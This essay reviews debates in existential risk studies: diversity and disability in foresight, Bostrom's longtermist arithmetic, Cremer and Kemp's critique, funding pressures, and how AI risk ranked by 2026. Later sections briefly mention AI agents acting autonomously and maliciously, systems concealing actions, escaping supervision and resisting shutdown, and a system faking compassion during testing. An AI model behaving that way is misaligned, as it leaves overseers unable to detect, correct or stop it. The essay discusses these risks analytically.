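A forecasting team needs people who make different mistakes, and varied backgrounds do not necessarily ensure this. Two people of different sexes and nationalities may have taken the same degree and read the same books. Wells-Jensen and Beard say that researchers usually assess diversity in foresight by expertise, affiliation, culture, role in an organisation and personal values. They argue that researchers should add disability to this list, but they describe no study that compares the forecasts of teams with and without disabled members.

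Some of the evidence Beard and Torres give is openly anecdotal. Beard has found that being neurodivergent makes them a creative partner in many projects but also causes many difficulties, and has spoken to others who feel the same. Beard and Torres also mention an informal survey of readers of *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular with researchers in the field, which found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. The blog's readers are not a sample of the field, but if the result does apply to it, it is a problem for their argument. The blog is also popular among effective altruists, whose shared outlook Beard and Torres think has narrowed the field, so a community can apparently have many neurodivergent members and still think alike about ethics.

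### Space settlement and bioethics

Some researchers hope that settling space would protect humanity against disasters on Earth. Every astronaut has to adapt to low gravity, strange light and cramped rooms. Wells-Jensen and Beard suggest that disabled people might do this more easily because they have more practice at adapting. For example, a blind crew member would not be hindered if the lights failed. But Wells-Jensen and Beard also cite Torres's argument that space settlement might itself be an existential risk, so the safety benefit depends on a disputed plan.

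Their more general point is about universal design, which means making things that people of all abilities can use. Controls that a blind astronaut can identify by touch also help a sighted astronaut who is looking elsewhere, just as the raised dots on the F and J keys help anyone who types. They note that researchers have studied universal design surprisingly little. They also write that diversity strengthens working groups in virtually all settings on Earth, citing a short 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*. That is thin support for such a broad claim, and the arithmetic of averages is a reason to expect exceptions.

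In bioethics, the dispute is about what people should try to improve. Wells-Jensen and Beard say the field has often accepted the transhumanist goal of overcoming human biology without examining it. Disabled people have reason to worry about this goal, since people pursuing enhancement would probably want to remove their differences first, and might treat anyone who refused as irrational or dangerous. Many disabled people say they want respect and accommodation rather than to be "spared" their condition.

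As an alternative, the two authors offer a social model of enhancement, which draws on the work of the philosopher Melinda Hall. Under this model, enhancement means giving people more opportunities to use their abilities, rather than increasing the abilities themselves, as transhumanists try to do. For example, a city enhances its citizens when it installs ramps and captions. The aim is to explore and develop life in a human body rather than leave it behind, and to let more people live well without controlling who will be born.

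The two kinds of enhancement are easier to combine than this contrast suggests. A person could support both captions and a voluntary treatment for deafness, and many transhumanists would also reject compulsory enhancement. The example works better as an illustration of how a field can neglect some people's values. If most of its members expect to benefit from enhancement, they may easily overlook how it looks to people whom others want to "correct". Disabled researchers are more likely to raise the matter.

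### Whether membership shapes method

Beard and Torres had already argued in "Ripples" that the field's membership affects its ideas. They describe its members as "overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied, and English speaking" and concentrated at a few wealthy universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia, and they acknowledge that they partly fit this description themselves. They give no figures, but Sundaram and Mani's later count of authors by country supports the claim about geography. Beard and Torres suspect that many marginalised people have little interest in the astronomical value of a posthuman future, and that some may find it callous when scholars from the traditions that produced colonialism present themselves as humanity's saviours.

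Beard and Torres's main evidence is a 2015 reanalysis of 40 studies of moral judgment. The studies covered dilemmas in which utilitarian reasoning conflicts with deontological reasoning, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes. Men preferred the utilitarian answer more strongly than women did. They suggest that a field with more women might rely less on putting numbers into decision formulas and be interested in a wider range of ethical views.

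The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. An average difference between men and women is weak evidence about the particular women who would join. If the field attracts people who already like utilitarian arguments, the women who apply may like them as much as the men do. The dilemmas also don't test how people choose research methods, and a deontologist can calculate probabilities as well as anyone. A field that wants a wider range of ethical views would do better to look for people who hold them than to use gender as a substitute.

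Beard and Torres also expect a wider range of cultures to bring back science fiction, including African, Asian and indigenous futures, as a way of thinking about risk. Wells-Jensen and Beard describe several such novels, including Nnedi Okorafor's *Binti*, in which a young Himba woman uses a form of mental self-stimulation, which they see as a sign of neurodiversity, to help negotiate peace with an alien people. Stories like this can suggest possibilities that researchers had not considered, but they can't show how likely those possibilities are.

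### The objection from merit

Wells-Jensen and Beard call it a terrible mistake to rely on "the most able", though they acknowledge the temptation. When humanity's survival is at stake, it seems reasonable to give the work to the best people available, whoever they are. A defender of merit could object that giving someone a post for their background means passing over a better researcher.

Separating recruitment from selection removes much of this disagreement. Suppose a field chooses the best 100 people from 1,000 applicants, then removes barriers so that 250 more can apply. If it still chooses the best 100, their average quality can only stay the same or rise. Hawking argued similarly, in a passage that Wells-Jensen and Beard quote, that nobody knows where the next great discovery will come from, so opening science to more people increases the chance of finding "the new Einstein". Someone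 who cares only about merit should therefore want accessible buildings, wider advertising and better schools, as long as they don't cost too much.

This reply does not justify choosing a weaker candidate for the sake of variety. For that, a recruiter needs the argument about groups, that someone with a worse individual record can improve the team by making different mistakes. The example of the three estimates shows that this argument can be correct, but the recruiter also needs a reason to expect this candidate to think differently, which a demographic category may not provide.

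Wells-Jensen and Beard also question how people recognise merit. They suggest that the experts on adapting to climate change may live in the Arctic, in the tropics or on small islands, far from the universities with the best reputations for studying it. Those who best understand the harms of AI may be prisoners, or people living through wars in which armies use autonomous weapons. Such people surely know things that a laboratory researcher doesn't. But nobody has first-hand experience of a catastrophe that has never happened, and judging whether a future AI system could cause one may take technical knowledge that experience of present harms doesn't give.

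The call to include everyone also has limits. The two authors say we can't tolerate transphobia, antisemitism or ultra-nationalism, and they want people to fight all systems of oppression as part of reducing risk. They call this a "pragmatic calculation" as well as a moral duty, but they do not compare such a large programme with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

### Existential hope as shared work

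Beard (2025), in *Existential Hope*, discusses shared responsibility for general readers. According to Cherry's review in the *Church Times*, Beard thinks hope grows out of courage, curiosity and the kind of compassion that leads people to tackle their problems together. Beard is wary of heroes and utopias, and ends the book with Archbishop Desmond Tutu on ubuntu, which stresses belonging, community and relationships. Ubuntu's emphasis on mutual dependence fits the objection to the fire scene, in which the students had divided people into rescuers and rescued.

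Foresight Institute's *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?* summarises an interview about the book in which Beard discusses why decisions about AI and global risk need a broad mix of people and their experience, "not just experts at the top". Beard also warns that aiming for a perfect final state may be dangerous, and thinks it safer for each generation to make its own improvements. This gives Beard another reason for inclusion. If nobody has a reliable plan for the whole future, people have to keep correcting course, and the people a policy hurts are often the first to notice that it has gone wrong. In an abstract for one of Beard's talks, CSER likewise describes hope as the work of many generations of "dreamers, engineers, and activists" who learned to cooperate across boundaries.

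Cherry finds the book prophetic in concluding that the forces threatening all of humanity are already diminishing and oppressing its most vulnerable members. This is plausibly true of climate change, and where it is true, listening to those people would warn everyone else earlier. An asteroid or a newly engineered virus, however, might have no earlier victims to learn from.

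## What pluralism means for longtermism and the priority of AI risk

Beard wants longtermists to stay in the field, with longtermism as one outlook among several. They object to a whole field ranking risks by a single ethical view. In the 2023 *Afterword*, Beard asks researchers to take the long view of "our own long-termism". Beard's Foresight Institute profile lists setting up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations among their policy work.

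Accepting or rejecting that view can change which of two dangers seems worse. Suppose one danger has a one in ten chance of killing 10% of the world's 8 billion people, and another has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. If only living people count, the first is ten times worse, with 80 million expected deaths against 8 million. But *Democratising Risk* cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. If they count equally, the expected loss from the second danger is about 10 trillion lives, which makes it over 100,000 times worse than the first, provided humanity would recover fully from the smaller disaster.

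### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom took this arithmetic much further in a passage that Beard and Torres quote. He supposes that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of life and gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct. He then asks what it would be worth to cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

10⁵⁴ life-years × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² life-years

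At 100 years each, that is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom claims only "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰, though his own inputs support a figure ten billion times larger. His stated conclusion would still follow if the estimate had a one in a trillion chance of being correct, so objecting that 1% is far too generous hardly weakens it.

Beard and Torres point out that readers can take this result in two ways. They can accept the method and conclude that almost nothing matters as much as existential risk, or they can decide that no sound method would value such a tiny change above the lives of everyone now living, and treat the calculation as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the method.

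The second reading draws support from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Beard and Torres also describe. A stranger claims they can create immense happiness or suffering, and demands something from you. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But Bayesian reasoners never give any possibility a probability of zero, so if the promised stakes are large enough, the expected value of complying exceeds the value of what you would give up.

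A longtermist could decide to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be, and people who ignore every tiny probability may also ignore their own small part in a large joint effort. A better reply is that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. If the chance of extinction this century is 1% and a programme can cut it by a tenth, the programme saves 8 million living people in expectation. Chappell (2026) makes a minimal argument of this kind in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. He asks philosophers who dismiss AI risk whether they are confident that it is negligible, or think we should ignore it even though it isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable.

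This reply defends the work but not longtermism, because it appeals to the interests of people alive today. To prioritize a small chance of extinction over a larger chance of a lesser disaster, a longtermist still has to count future people and therefore decide how to add up lives.

Beard came to this subject through the "Repugnant Conclusion", and the podcast interview *Why the Future Matters* (2025) covers how it shaped their career. If the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, then 2 trillion people with one unit each is a better outcome than 10 billion people with 100 units each, even if one unit makes a life barely worth living. Many people find this unacceptable, but philosophers have found that the known ways of avoiding it have other unwelcome results. This difficulty is a good reason not to build a field on one theory of population, though it applies to longtermism's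 rivals too.

### The critique by Cremer and Kemp

Carla Zoe Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, by which they mean the view that in some situations we may have to choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future. Beard and Torres assign transhumanism to the first wave and longtermism to the second, but Cremer and Kemp treat the two as mutually reinforcing parts of one outlook.

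As evidence of dominance, they report that Bostrom's two defining papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while Liu and colleagues' paper on vulnerability and exposure had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers, published in 2002 and 2013, did have longer to gather citations than the other, published in 2018. They also find techno-utopian ideas in the field's best-known popular books and in the writing of an important funder.

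Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. They also point to an odd consequence of Bostrom's definition. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

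These surveys don't measure how many people care about the far future. Longtermists also often say that their view doesn't require utilitarianism, but Cremer and Kemp have a good answer. They say that other moral theories may explain why extinction would be terrible, but that this doesn't show that most of what matters lies in the distant future, or that we should maximise it. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but object to relying on it alone.

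Cremer and Kemp propose separating three questions that Bostrom's definition combines: how catastrophes happen, whether extinction would be bad, and what kind of society is good. Researchers could then estimate the chance of a famine that kills a billion people without agreeing on the value of posthumans. This would remove much of the ethical dispute from the estimates, but somebody would still have to decide which estimates are worth making. Cremer and Kemp want democratic deliberation to settle that. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that harm humanity.

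Their main criticism is hard to test because they describe the approach as an ideal type and accept that not every publication supports all of it. A researcher who rejects transhumanism but calculates expected value can still count as partly techno-utopian. They also say the field has no coherent alternative, but Beard and Torres describe systems thinking as a second dominant paradigm.

### Reception and funding

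By Cremer's account, the paper went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and she and her co-author, Kemp, lost sleep, friends and mentors by writing it. Some reviewers responded with care. Others said that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it didn't dominate, and that the movement was already diverse and open to criticism. Cremer says some of these people tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately told the pair that they might lose EA funding if they criticised central figures in the movement, though Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

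This fits the worry in "Ripples" that researchers censor themselves, for which Beard and Torres had little evidence. They refer to one possible case, compiled by the researcher Simon Knutsson, and decline to comment on whether his allegations are true. Cremer's testimony is more direct, but she was a party to the dispute, and she and her co-author did publish. It is hard to tell how many people stayed silent, because they leave no record.

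The sums involved make the fear understandable. *Democratising Risk* reports that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Researchers whose work did not appeal to Open Philanthropy had few other funders of that size to approach.

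The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, replied to Cremer that he was sorry about her experience and was keen to fund detailed criticism of EA and longtermism. His generous reply is evidence against the idea that the movement's leaders punish dissent. But if critics have to seek funding from the people they criticise, those people still choose which criticism to support.

EA may soon have much more money to give. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026), a blog post by a critic of longtermism, quotes MacAskill as expecting "a huge unlock of charitable money" after the stock market flotation of Anthropic, an AI company. If that money arrives, some people who study the dangers of AI will depend on wealth from building AI. A wider set of donors would reduce this conflict of interest, whatever their ethical views.

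Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted *Democratising Risk* in their anthology, so Beard engages with criticism of the field in practice. However, Kemp, who co-wrote the paper, worked at the same centre as Beard and agrees with Beard about a good deal. Publishing a forceful defence of strong longtermism would be a harder test of Beard's ethical pluralism.

### How effective altruists came to put AI first

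Members of EA ask how neglected, tractable and important a problem is. These three questions make up the NTI framework, which Open Philanthropy first developed. Neglect matters because the first researchers on a problem usually find the easiest gains. Suppose climate change were twice as dangerous as AI but had 100 times as much funding, and that every doubling of funding brought the same progress on either problem. An extra pound would then do 50 times as much good if spent on AI.

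Beard and Torres report that this reasoning led many longtermists in EA to work on the "control problem" of building a superintelligent machine whose values match ours. They add that these people thought AI was more neglected than nuclear security or climate change and tractable enough for their resources to make a difference, but did not necessarily think it was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Climate change can also rank lower on importance. The EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that the scientific consensus is that climate change will be extremely damaging but is unlikely to end civilisation.

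A ranking based on neglect should change as funding increases. If funders respond to the 2026 alarm about AI by spending heavily on safety, the framework could favour spending the next pound elsewhere, even while the danger grows.

Beard and Torres think the framework's idea of importance is too simple and depends too much on the values of whoever applies it. They describe an alternative that divides importance into three properties. Significance is how widely a risk extends across the world and future generations. Urgency is how soon it is likely to arrive. Ineluctability is how hard it is for civilisation to avoid confronting it. A risk that we almost certainly have to neutralise to survive takes precedence over one that may never arise.

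They attribute this test to "one account" without naming anyone, so it is safer to call it an idea that Beard endorsed with Torres than Beard's own method. It may come from Torres's separate work on "Great Challenges". Torres (2018) named three such challenges in *Facing disaster*: environmental degradation, the spread of destructive technologies, and superintelligent algorithms with the wrong values. Torres thus put AI among the top dangers at the time, and even measured these dangers by the loss of expected value, as a longtermist would.

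In 2020, Beard and Torres used the test to favour environmental and political problems over dangers that were "further off, speculative and avoidable". They gave self-replicating nanobots as their example of a distant danger, but AI control also fitted much of the description.

The test has two weaknesses. Significance still depends on values, since someone has to decide how much later generations count. The test also gives avoidable risks lower priority, though they may be especially good ones to work on. If people can prevent a disaster by not building something, persuading them not to build it could be the easiest remedy. The NTI framework would give such a risk higher priority because it is more tractable.

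### AI by the same test in late 2026

A superintelligence that escaped human control would be as significant as any other risk, and this risk has clearly become more urgent since 2020. Axios reported in September 2026 on AI agents that had acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways beyond human understanding. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also notes that the year's International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of making humanity lose control. AI would first have to become far better at carrying out long plans on its own, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, reaching real-world systems and staying on when people try to switch it off. The assessment predates much of the year's progress, so it gives limited reassurance about December's systems. Either way, AI can no longer be grouped with nanobots as a distant risk.

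Ineluctability is harder to judge, because it depends on whether people can stop. Beard and Torres question Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", the claim that humanity will obtain every important capability technology makes possible unless research effectively ceases. The conjecture therefore allows for a halt, and they ask why people couldn't simply stop research they expected to end in doom. Beard returned to the point in a 2025 interview on what the host of *Why the Future Matters* calls "the myth of the unstoppable tech future".

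Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. But by September 2026 industry leaders were calling for slower development, and some people wanted laws and treaties to enforce it, according to LaBossiere's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026). A slowdown is therefore possible, but companies and governments still have strong reasons to continue.

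Even a halt would not make AI unimportant under this test. Companies are already building powerful systems, so people will have to make the technology safe, restrict it or accept the danger. They can hardly avoid that decision, even though they can avoid superintelligence. On that reading, AI also has high ineluctability, and it now ranks near the top under a test that counted against distant technologies in 2020. Climate change still ranks high too, because it is already happening.

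### Beard's view of AI

Beard emphasizes what happens when AI meets human institutions. In the *Afterword*, Beard endorses safety researchers' shift in focus from what an advanced system could do in theory to the difficulty of aligning AI with society and its values. Beard also highlights a chapter on military AI, which suggests that people may have worried too much about autonomous weapons and too little about AI's connection to nuclear weapons.

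The nuclear case shows why this emphasis matters. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. A later interview with Beard covers Petrov, according to *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*. If a government replaced someone like him with an AI system, or gave him less time to question one, an ordinary error could start a nuclear war without any superintelligence. A researcher who studied only the control problem might miss this danger.

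In the same interview, Beard discusses practical AI safety projects that combine social and technical work, and the idea of aligning AI by building its character. According to Foresight Institute, Beard thinks it may be safer to build AI that is compassionate and curious about what people value than to make it follow fixed rules. This is plausible because no list of rules will cover every situation. But it is easier to check whether a system broke a rule than whether it is compassionate, and a system might only imitate compassion during testing. Beard's suggestion therefore needs technical research as well as philosophy.

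Beard takes AI seriously but treats it as one of several risks that matter. Their Foresight profile lists it alongside climate change, social transitions and environmental breakdown. Beard's 2025 book *Existential Hope* has twelve chapters, one of which is "Thinking Machines", in the part about how humanity reached its present position.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument over AI's priority intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. LaBossiere reports that Coxon saw a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future unless AI development slowed, and that some people put the chance at 10%.

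Some writers had already put AI above everything else. For example, Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) says that human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. It mainly calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. That is correct about the stakes if extinction happens, but it doesn't settle how to divide effort between an uncertain extinction and other disasters that may be more likely.

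Critics distrust the people warning about AI. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. LaBossiere suggests that established companies may welcome rules that keep out new competitors. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees an apparently coordinated effort to publicise Coxon's resignation among "TESCREAL" people, an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. These suspicions may be justified, but they are little help in judging whether the danger is real, because companies can profit from reassuring governments as well as from frightening them.

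Other objections are about the claim itself. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies the disaster researchers' formula, using "exposure" to mean the value at risk. He thinks "AI" is too vague to name a hazard, and that losses far more ordinary than extinction are much more likely. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) assesses three further objections, including that talk of extinction is a distraction and that people will have checkpoints at which to intervene. The checkpoint argument depends on people noticing the trouble and being able to act, and an AI that could hide its actions and resist shutdown would undermine both.

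Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, does not fit neatly on either side. He fears that AI could cause human extinction, and he thinks utilitarians at AI companies might risk it for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Utilitarian arithmetic supports that gamble fairly directly if simulated minds count as much as ours and can be far more numerous. Someone with that view could regard humanity's replacement as a success, though most people would call it an existential catastrophe. Ethical variety is a practical safeguard here because people with different values have a reason to object before anyone acts on this reasoning.

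Urgency does favour some convergence. If AI is likely to become dangerous within a few years, more people should probably move to it from slower risks. A ten-year study loses value if the important decisions come in five years. But if there is an even chance that they come after the study is finished, it loses only about half its value, so the field should keep some slow projects while the date is uncertain.

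People who move to AI don't all have to work on it in the same way. Nobody knows whether the first catastrophe would come from a system that evades control, a false nuclear alarm or a company that takes too much power, and each needs different expertise. Emergencies also tempt people to hand decisions to a small group, and Cremer and Kemp's response risk is greatest when they do. If governments can still stop or slow AI development, historians of arms control and scholars of bargaining between states may be as useful as the engineers who understand the models.
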